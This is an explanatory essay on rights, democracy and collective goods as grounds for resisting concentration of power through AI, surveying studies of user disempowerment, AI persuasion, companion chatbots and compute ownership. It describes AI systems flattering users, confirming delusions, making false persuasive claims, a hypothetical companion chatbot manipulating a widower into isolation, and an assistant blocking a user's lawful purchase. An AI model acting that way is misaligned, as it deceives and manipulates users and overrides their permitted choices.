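# Rights, democracy and collective goods as grounds for resisting AI-driven concentration of power

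## What is AI said to erode, and what counts as a ground for resisting it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of techniques that computers use to draw inferences from data, generate text and images, and pursue goals within limits. Governments use it in welfare offices and courts, companies use it to run search engines, shops and social networks, and many people now routinely consult AI assistants. Critics mainly worry that AI may weaken people's control over their own choices, loosen the ties that let a society act together, and put more power into fewer hands. The dispute is partly empirical and partly moral, because someone who accepts that such a change is under way can still ask who is entitled to object to it, and why. Political philosophers' answers rest on a few concepts, chiefly autonomy, cohesion, power, and the difference between a misfortune and a wrong.

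### Autonomy and social cohesion

An autonomous person governs her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual conditions for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions concern her capacity for rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values she acts on be in some sense her own, and not the product of manipulation. Autonomy therefore differs from freedom, which concerns her ability to act on her desires, wherever they came from. If an advertiser manipulates her into wanting a product and then sells it to her, she may be as free as before, but she is less autonomous.

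These conditions mostly concern a person's mind, but Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that circumstances matter too. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked the man, and his mind may be sound, yet he cannot lead his life on his own terms because the pit leaves him only trivial choices. So autonomy requires adequate options, the capacity to judge them, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Wall himself thinks adequacy is too low a standard. He also denies that more options are always better, since some entice people away from plans they care about. But the adequacy standard is usually enough for recognising a loss of autonomy.

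The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar account of autonomy, in which competence supports both authenticity and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices). It also says that researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy for people's interactions with AI, which is one reason AI's effects on autonomy are hard to measure.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, gives the everyday example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and wants the forest to stay, but she is short of time and asks an assistant to draft her public comment. The draft misstates her position, through error or manipulation. If she sends it, her action no longer expresses her values, even though nobody forced her and she could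 have written her own comment. The assistant might also have influenced her earlier, by persuading her that the forest was degraded scrubland or by pressing her towards the view that economic needs come first.

Not every kind of reliance should count as a loss. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by GPS, and can no longer do so by the stars, have lost a skill but no control that matters, and that adults sometimes defer to others willingly. Their proposed test, which does not include coercion, is whether a person ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not her own, or actions at odds with her values. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which deals with robots that adapt to their users, likewise describes the erosion of autonomy as gradual and possible without coercion. It adds that a robot that anticipates its user's wishes and spares her effort scores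 well on the usual measures of efficiency and engagement, so its designers may see the erosion as success.

Social cohesion is harder to define because it belongs to no single person. *Reconsidering Social Cohesion* (Chan, To and Chan, 2006) proposed a definition that later researchers such as Yu (2019) repeat. It covers relations among people and groups and between society and the state, both marked by trust, a sense of belonging, and a willingness to participate and help. Because nobody can observe all this directly, statistical offices measure several dimensions, which *Social Cohesion Concept and Measurement* (2024) says include confidence in institutions, social connections, shared values and inequality. For a question about power, a narrower meaning is more useful: the trust, shared knowledge and contact across groups that let people who disagree live and decide together. Neighbours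 who vote for opposing parties have cohesion in this sense if they both trust the vote count, rely on roughly the same facts, and still talk to each other.

AI could erode trust between people through everyday use. An office worker with a half-formed idea, for example, might once have tried it out on a colleague, which meant admitting that she was stuck and owing a favour afterwards. An AI assistant answers at once and she owes it nothing in return, but asking a colleague, though slightly uncomfortable, also helped the two of them to trust each other. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 knowledge workers scenarios about office tasks. Participants were less inclined to seek colleagues' help after work done with AI, especially after brainstorming. The study measured stated intentions about imagined office situations, so extending its findings from colleagues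 to citizens is still conjecture.

The effect can also go in either direction. In the experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), AI help aimed at each individual's messages increased the number of messages and widened the separation between opinion groups, while help aimed at the relationship kept people with different opinions talking and reduced the separation.

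The office worker may have lost no autonomy, since she considered her options and chose the convenient one. But if most of her colleagues do the same, the office loses something that none of them decided to give up.

### Power over other people

When people lose autonomy, others can gain power over them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant imagined people handing more and more decisions to the tools of the two leading AI companies. People would become worse at thinking critically, and the companies would gain influence over them.

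In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to", which is roughly ability, from "power over", which is a relation between agents. Alice has power over Bob, at a minimum, if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can affect his interests, for instance by breaking his arm. She can affect his options by threatening to have his arm broken unless he hands over his employer's secrets, so that he can no longer keep quiet and stay unharmed. Or she can affect his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that the disclosure would benefit the public. In the last case Alice may be telling the truth and doing nothing wrong, so calling something power does not condemn it. Power over someone is also an ability to affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires, which Alice has even when she does not use it.

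Lazar measures such power in three ways:

- Degree is how substantial and how robust the effects are. The power to decide whether Bob lives is greater in degree than the power to decide which advertisements he sees.
- Scope is how much of Bob's life, and how many different choices, the power reaches.
- Concentration is how many people the same agent has power over.

An agent can have very little power over each person and still have substantial power over the group. Suppose that a million voters divide evenly between two candidates, and that the owner of a news feed can raise each voter's chance of choosing the owner's preferred candidate by half a percentage point. The owner has almost no power over any one voter, but can shift about 5,000 votes across the electorate, which gives the preferred candidate a lead of about 10,000. Critics of AI use "concentration of power" to mean that few agents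 hold power over many people, and the example shows why they may worry about it even where no individual could notice the effect.

AI can serve all three of Alice's methods. Officials and firms act on people's interests when they use it to help allocate housing, visas, loans or insurance, as do judges when they consult a program's predictions about bail or parole. It also makes surveillance faster and cheaper than it was with human watchers. Software can remove options by making an act impossible, whereas a law can only forbid it. Meta, for example, put a four-foot boundary around each avatar in its virtual world Horizons so that users cannot grope one another there. A developer that trains an assistant to refuse certain requests removes options in the same way. Search engines, recommender systems that choose what a user sees next and, increasingly, assistants that select and summarise information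 can influence users' beliefs and desires. Lazar stresses that there is no neutral way to rank information, so the people who design these systems exercise power whether they want to or not.

He also argues that AI increases power on all of these measures. A lender that can switch off a borrower's car as soon as a payment is late has a greater degree of power than one that must send debt collectors. The scope of power widens as people do more through computers. His example of concentration is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe's chief executive can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another, whereas an individual would once have had to go through legislatures and courts.

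The holder of power is often a company, as in most of these cases, or a state, which may run such systems itself or rely on a company's. Private individuals can hold it too. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) describes the power platforms have over their users, the power platforms give some users over others, for example to harass or deceive them, and the slower changes platforms make to society's roles and norms.

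Whether an AI system can itself hold power is disputed. Lazar's rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails the test, and the power belongs to whoever installed it. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude already pass the test, which does not require consciousness or moral responsibility. He is more cautious in the lecture on the algorithmic city, where he treats a person's relation to a bot as, so far, a relation to the people who design or deploy it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further than either text and counts AI as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises.

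### From a bad outcome to a ground for objecting

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an AI personal assistant that will not let its user buy meat because the purchase would conflict with norms its developer has built in. The paper argues that if anyone coerces the user here, it is the person or organisation that chose those norms, and the assistant is only the means.

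The user may miss a dinner he wanted, which is bad for him, but one party wrongs another when it treats him in a way it owed him not to. Raz's man in the pit is in a dreadful position, though nobody has wronged him. The assistant's user, by contrast, might become healthier without meat and still have a complaint against the developer.

A ground is a moral reason that entitles someone to object to an exercise of power and to ask for a remedy, such as compensation, a duty, a ban, a limit on power, or a change in who decides. Which remedy fits depends on the ground. If the user objects to the lost dinner, the developer can lift the block and apologise. If he objects that a company sets dietary rules for him at all, lifting the block hardly helps, since the company could restore it. He would want a limit on what developers may impose, or a say in the rules. Having a ground does not guarantee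 that he will get his way, because other considerations can outweigh a sound objection.

The complaint about the dinner is instrumental, meaning that the objection to power is based on its results. Instrumental arguments about AI usually concern larger stakes, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states their burden of proof. Concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, since it may then be harder to monitor. Instrumental arguments therefore depend on evidence and forecasts, and good results count against them.

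The complaint about the company's rules is non-instrumental because the objection is to the power itself. The user need not show that the rule about meat is foolish. He objects to living under a standard he does not accept, and a wiser standard would not remove that objection. Lazar's objections to power, which he bases on freedom, equality and self-determination, are also non-instrumental. Such arguments do not depend on forecasts, but anyone who makes them has to explain what is wrong with power that harms nobody and how much that wrong should weigh against real benefits. The paper with the meat example concedes that the charge of coercion needs more argument than the example provides.

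### Five grounds

*AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey chapter, divides its subject into justice, democracy and rights. A finer division is more useful for objections to concentrated power, where five grounds recur.

- Individual rights: each person has claims, for instance to privacy, that others may not override merely because it would be useful to do so.
- Uncontrolled power: people have a complaint when they are subject to a power that they do not control, whether or not its holder ever uses it.
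- Democratic authority: decisions about the shared terms of a society's life belong to its members, and nobody else may take them without their authorisation.
- Collective goods: people can enjoy some goods, such as public trust, only together, and damage to these goods wrongs them in a way that a sum of private losses leaves out.
- Economic leverage: those who govern have reason to listen to people whose work they need, so citizens may object to changes that would make them dispensable.

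The grounds for resistance include both instrumental and non-instrumental arguments. The complaint about uncontrolled power is usually non-instrumental. The argument from economic leverage is largely instrumental, since citizens value that leverage for the political influence it protects. Sharma and colleagues report a related argument from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who expect that as AI displaces people from central roles in the economy and culture, people will become less able to keep those systems in line with human values. Rights, democracy and collective goods have both instrumental and non-instrumental defenders.

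The same facts can also support several grounds for resistance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private firms that set norms for speech and visibility on a massive scale, often outside publicly recognised institutions. A writer whose posts vanish under such norms might complain that the firm has violated her right to speak. Her readers have not lost their own right to speak, but they might ask who authorised the firm to set those norms.

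## How good is the evidence of lost autonomy, weaker cohesion and concentrated power?

All five grounds depend on factual claims, such as that somebody has uncontrolled power or that public trust has fallen. Researchers now have fairly good measurements of what happens in single conversations with AI and of who owns the chips it runs on. They know much less about cohesion, or about how far owning chips gives anyone power over the public.

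### Autonomy in conversations with an assistant

The main evidence on autonomy comes from Sharma and colleagues. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs, value judgements or actions go wrong in the ways shown by their example of the woman and the forest. They looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

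A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower the user. A doctor has this potential with every patient because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but whether the patient loses anything depends on what she does.

One Claude model discarded conversations where the question hardly arises, such as requests for code, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. Reality distortion is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information. Value judgement distortion is severe if the user systematically hands over her moral judgement, and action distortion if she outsources decisions in many areas of her life. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the four researchers, published these approximate rates:

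| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential for reality distortion is rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one recurring pattern, users asked what to text a romantic interest, accepted the answer nearly word for word, and came back for the next message.

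The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message she had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell the assistant.

The severe rates are less reliable than they look. When Sharma and colleagues checked the model's grades against human judgements, over 95% fell within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. An error of one level is enough to grade a moderate conversation as severe. For action distortion, moderate cases outnumber severe ones by about fifty to one, so misgrading even a small proportion of them as severe would raise the severe rate a great deal. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. People asked friends,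 magazines and fortune-tellers whether to leave their partners before they could ask Claude, and the data don't show whether those advisers did better or worse.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential to undermine users' autonomy got more approval than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but it stayed high where users had taken on false beliefs. So the absence of complaints is poor evidence that people have kept their autonomy. Exchanges with this potential became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. A different set of users may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to confide in an assistant.

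These results are weaker evidence of concentrated power. The assistant most often distorted beliefs through sycophancy, agreeing with what users already suspected, and users asked for its verdicts and seldom pushed back. A man whose assistant agrees that his colleagues are stalking him has lost some autonomy, but that agreement hasn't made him do anything that someone at Anthropic wanted. To show that AI lets some people steer others, one needs evidence that it can shift people's beliefs or behaviour in a direction somebody has chosen.

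### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who was trying to raise the rating, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

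The AI raised agreement by about 13 or 14 points more than the control conversation did. The equivalent figure was 4.7 points for randomly recruited members of the public and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most of them later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their figure then rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 below the AI's.

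The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing which partners told them false things, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. By Sharma and colleagues' test, someone who ends up with false beliefs has lost autonomy even if she found the argument instructive.

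The 13-point rise measures movement on a rating scale, not the share of people who changed sides. Among those who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for that charity increased it by about 7 pence.

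Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

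A single conversation with an AI can move opinion more than a conversation with an expert, and a little of the effect lasts. However, the participants were paid volunteers, and their conversation partners were strangers who wrote to them. The owner of the news feed in the earlier example needed to shift each voter by only half a percentage point, and a million voters were already looking at the feed. A campaign with a persuasive chatbot first has to get voters to talk to it for a quarter of an hour.

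Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways in which such persuasion could concentrate influence. Only rich campaigns, companies and states may be able to afford the best systems. Or developers may decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give them influence even if every campaign had equal access. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one. The experiments cannot show which of these will happen, because none varied who had the AI. Whether persuading someone in this way violates her rights is a separate question.

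### Cohesion

The evidence on cohesion is thinner, and much of it is about loneliness. The usual worry is that AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, might replace human company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced interaction with other people. This does not show that companionship is the cause, because people who are already withdrawing from others may be more likely to turn to a companion.

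Experiments can separate these possibilities. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. But the trial was short, and people assigned to a chatbot may respond differently from people who seek one out.

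AI may even reduce loneliness for some older people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which loneliness fell over two months among frequent users of an AI smart speaker. However, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials, with 190 participants in all, and found no statistically significant reduction in loneliness. The best estimate was a fall of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the trials are compatible with both a very large benefit and serious harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, acknowledges that some groups of users become dependent on chatbots or let them displace human contact, but finds that nobody has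 yet measured this as a causal effect on whole populations.

Even firm results on loneliness would not show whether AI weakens political cohesion, because a lonely person may still trust the vote count and someone with many friends may never speak to anyone who votes differently. The earlier experiments on office workers and on messages between people who disagree are more relevant, but their results differ. The office experiment suggests that AI reduces contact between people, while the messaging experiment suggests that AI can increase it with the right design.

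The evidence on shared facts is just as mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and others in which it talked people into them. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that conversational AI increases political knowledge about as much as people's own internet searches do. None of these studies shows that AI has weakened cohesion in any society. They do suggest that the effects depend largely on how developers design and instruct a system, so critics can object to those specific choices.

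### Computing capacity

On 19 November 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in a speech that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. He called this a glaring democratic deficit, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

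Epoch adds up different chips by converting each into a number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) with the same peak speed, which may differ from useful speed in practice. Its data also miss some owners. An Epoch AI newsletter post gives a share of about two-thirds for the same five companies. By either figure, ownership is highly concentrated and becoming slightly more so.

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, because companies built faster than governments and universities did. Public bodies therefore have less capacity of their own to fall back on, relative to companies. But a large private share does not show that companies act together, and they often compete.

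The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them to build leading models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Later figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents for these five, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch thinks were running. If chips took longer to install and only 12 million were running, the five developers' share would be about half.

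Owning chips gives a company some power over those who rent them. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from its rival xAI, for up to $15 billion a year, and xAI could presumably decline to renew the lease. But Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and others, which limits what xAI could demand.

Power over the public is harder to infer from chips, because a share of computing capacity is a poor measure of it. Concentration in Lazar's sense depends on how many people an agent can affect. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and only about half of that went on running its products, yet it serves around a billion people. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta devoted about half of its chips to recommender systems, including the one that fills Instagram feeds. A firm that rented the same number of chips to study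 proteins would have very little power over what anyone sees or believes. The 71% therefore measures control of an important resource, and power over people depends on how its holders use it.

Some trends also spread the use of AI even as its ownership concentrates. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At those rates, a job that costs $100 today would cost between 11 cents and $11 a year later. A tenants' association that could never have paid for expert advice may be able to afford an assistant that explains a lease. But the advice may be poor, and the landlord may still be able to afford a better system.

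Open-weight models further weaken a developer's hold over its users. The developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run the model, and cannot easily withdraw or alter a copy that someone already has. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged open-weight models such as DeepSeek's to be not too far behind in quality. However, anyone who has to rent a server to run the model still depends on the server's owner. Being slightly behind may also matter a great deal in a contest, such as an election or a lawsuit, where the other side has the better system.

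### Forecasts of extreme concentration

Türk's speech included both a measurement, the 70% figure for chip ownership, and a forecast that AI may soon be able to cut off the critical infrastructure of whole communities. Fears that a handful of people will hold power over everyone else are also forecasts, and they need more evidence than current ownership shares.

In a simple extrapolation by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their use each year, while the world total triples. After *t* years their share is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which reaches 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch calls this illustration naive, and the formula must fail by the sixth year, when the share would pass 100%. Before then, either the two companies' growth must slow to the industry's pace or the industry must grow faster. Faster industry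 growth would be hard to pay for, because annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output.

Even control of 80% of the chips in use would not amount to extreme concentration of power. To meet the burden of proof described earlier, a forecaster would have to show that rivals with older or open-weight models could not keep up, and that courts, regulators and users could not stop the leading companies from exploiting their advantage. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast of gradual disempowerment also requires that people lose the economic roles that now give them influence.

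The anonymous expert in the previous section imagined people handing more and more decisions to two companies, and present evidence supports some parts of such forecasts more than others. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for something like this in one conversation in 6,000. A few people therefore appear to hand over decisions on a large scale, but one week of data cannot show whether the habit will become widespread. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about two points of persuasion lasted for months after what was often a single conversation on an issue. They leave to future research whether someone who talks to an assistant every day would be affected far more or would learn to discount it.

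For now, the forecasts only weakly support instrumental objections based on a coming catastrophe. People who object to a company's present ability to shape what a billion people read can already cite the measurements.

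## What can individual rights protect?

Experiments show that an AI can change what someone thinks, but not whether anyone wrongs her in the process. People who think she is wronged usually say she has a right against whoever built or used the system.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave the standard analysis of such rights in 1913. One person has a claim against another exactly when the other owes her a duty. If a tenant has a right to privacy in her flat, her landlord has a duty not to let himself in. He owes that duty to her, so if he breaks it he wrongs her in particular, and he can't excuse himself by saying that it was convenient to enter. Anyone who appeals to a right against AI, such as a "right to autonomy", therefore has to say who bears the duty and what it requires, because the right is too vague otherwise.

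### Interests and choices

Philosophers disagree about what rights are for. Interest theorists think rights protect people's well-being. In Joseph Raz's version, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person has a right when one of her interests is a sufficient reason to place somebody else under a duty. Choice theorists, following H. L. A. Hart, think a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. A tenant, for example, can invite her landlord in, insist that he stay out, or decide whether to sue him if he enters anyway.

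Both theories have awkward cases. Babies cannot control anyone's duties, so choice theorists seem to deny them rights. Interest theorists have trouble with promises. If a man promises a friend to look after the friend's mother, the mother benefits, but only the friend can release him from the promise, which suggests that the friend holds the right.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant every day what to eat, which jobs to apply for and whether to stay with her partner, and follows its advice. A choice theorist would say that nobody wrongs her as long as she understands the arrangement and can end it. She is exercising control over her own affairs, and a developer who made the assistant refuse to answer, for her own good, would show her less respect. The choice theorist can object if the developer misled her about how reliable the assistant is, but has weaker grounds for objecting if she gradually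 loses the ability to judge for herself, since each choice was valid when she made it.

An interest theorist can object earlier. The woman has an interest in running her own life, which might justify a duty on the developer not to encourage dependence, even if she would happily waive it. But she also has an interest in being free to defer to others, so a rule that stopped her from delegating would damage the autonomy it was supposed to protect. Regulating the developer's conduct makes more sense, for instance by forbidding it to hide the assistant's uncertainty or discourage her from asking friends.

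So under either theory, a competent adult who knowingly hands over decisions and can take them back has little ground for complaint. If millions of people do this, a few companies may still gain a great deal of power, but the objection to that power will need a different ground.

### Freedom of thought

Rights are more useful when somebody interferes with a person's thinking without their consent. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion in Article 18 and the right to hold opinions without interference in Article 19. States may restrict what people say, for example to protect someone's reputation, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads both articles as allowing no restriction on what people think.

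*The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) describes freedom of thought as the right to form opinions without interference, to keep one's thoughts private, not to be punished for them, and to be protected from cognitive manipulation. A regime forcing a dissident to recant is a familiar violation of this freedom, while AI mostly raises the issue of manipulation. "Cognitive liberty" is a newer and broader term. The legal scholar Nita Farahany uses it in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) to mean a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, which would also cover devices that read brain activity.

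The treaty places its duties on states. A government must not manipulate its citizens' thoughts, and it must take reasonable steps to stop companies from doing so. But a user cannot sue a chatbot company under the treaty itself, so she depends on her government to pass a suitable law.

Because nothing can justify interference with thought, "interference" has to mean something fairly serious. Preachers and newspaper columnists try to change people's opinions, and banning all such attempts would destroy the freedom of expression that Article 19 also protects. Legislators therefore have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

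Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is hidden. A persuader openly offers reasons and leaves the other person to weigh them. A robber with a gun also acts openly, but he coerces his victim by leaving no acceptable alternative. A manipulator covertly influences a decision, usually by exploiting some weakness in how the person decides. That person is unaware of the influence, could not easily discover it, and believes she is deciding for herself. Digital services make manipulation easier because they collect data about each user's weaknesses, can adjust what each user sees, and are so familiar that people stop noticing them.

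By this test, an AI that wins an argument by offering many accurate reasons is persuading, not manipulating, even if it is far better at it than any human. The AI in the persuasion experiments did roughly this, except when it made false claims. Those count as deception if the system presents as true what its developer has reason to know is false. The objection that persuasion isn't manipulation is therefore correct, and it means the right doesn't protect against a lot of influence. A company whose assistant honestly argued a million people into the same opinion would not have violated anyone's freedom of thought, though those people might still object to the company having so much influence.

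The test may also exclude too much. A mother who says "after everything I've done for you" hides nothing, and her son may give in even though he knows exactly what she is doing. In a 2022 paper on online manipulation, Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless rather than covert, meaning that they choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person good reasons. This account suits AI better in one respect, because a developer that trains a system to keep users talking may not know which tricks the system has learned, but may well not care whether they give users good reasons. However, plenty of ordinary advertising is also careless in this sense, so a law based on Klenk's account would need further conditions.

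### A companion chatbot under the EU's ban

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains such a law. Article 5(1)(a) bans a practice if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
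- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Imagine a widower who talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. The company has trained it to prolong conversations, because subscribers who talk more are more likely to renew. When he mentions he will be at his sister's for the weekend, the chatbot says it will be frightened on its own and asks him to stay. He cancels the visit. This happens all year, until his sister stops inviting him.

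The plea is probably deceptive, since there is no good reason to think that the chatbot will be frightened. The widower may half know this, but he does not know that training selected such pleas for their effect on users like him. So on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the influence is hidden even though the message is on his screen. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training and fall under the ban without anyone intending it. This counts against a reply the company might make, that it never planned the plea and so did nothing "purposefully".

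It is harder to show that the widower would otherwise have gone to his sister's. The company could measure the effect of the pleas by withholding them from randomly chosen users and comparing how long each group stays online. A difference would show an effect on users in general, which helps because the ban covers distorting the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, but it would not show that the pleas affected this particular man.

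The harm must also be significant, and the act's preamble mentions important adverse effects on health or finances. One missed weekend would not count, but a year of isolation that ended in depression might. The company's lawyers could point out that trials of companion chatbots have so far found no clear effect on loneliness.

The widower's moral complaint does not depend on this last condition. If the chatbot's maker deceived him into staying at home, it wronged him on the first weekend, even if he enjoyed it. The ban covers only the more harmful cases, which is reasonable for a rule that can take a whole product off the market, but it leaves the smaller wrongs to other laws. Radsch writes that there is no baseline prohibition on mental interference. That is too strong for the EU, where the ban has applied since February 2025, but a user would struggle to prove that all its conditions were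 met.

The company might also argue that the widower agreed to this when he subscribed. People can consent to influence they don't see. A smoker might choose an app that steers her away from cigarettes by methods she would rather not know about. But she chose the app's aim, whereas the widower wanted companionship and never agreed to give up his weekends. Radsch adds that consent means little when firms build AI into products that people cannot realistically avoid. That point applies better to an assistant inside a phone's operating system than to a companion app, which the widower could delete, at least before he came to depend on it.

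The chatbot's benefits to him don't settle the matter either. It will talk to him at three in the morning, when his sister is asleep, and some people would otherwise have nobody to talk to. This is a good argument against banning companion chatbots altogether. But the company could offer the same conversation without the pleas, which are still manipulative even though the chatbot gives him an extra option.

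*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act without changing Article 5(1)(a). It added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither ban requires proof that the system distorted anyone's decisions or caused significant harm in the particular case.

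The two new bans fit different theories of rights. An adult can permit an intimate image of herself, so she controls other people's duties, as choice theory describes. Children cannot give that permission, and the ban that covers them protects their interests regardless of what they say, which fits interest theory.

### Contesting a decision

People also need protection from decisions that others make about them with AI's help. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It gave the students neither evidence nor grounds. A student who has never supported such a group might suspect that the software misread a joke or confused her with someone else, but she cannot correct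 the mistake without knowing what it was.

In the EU, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

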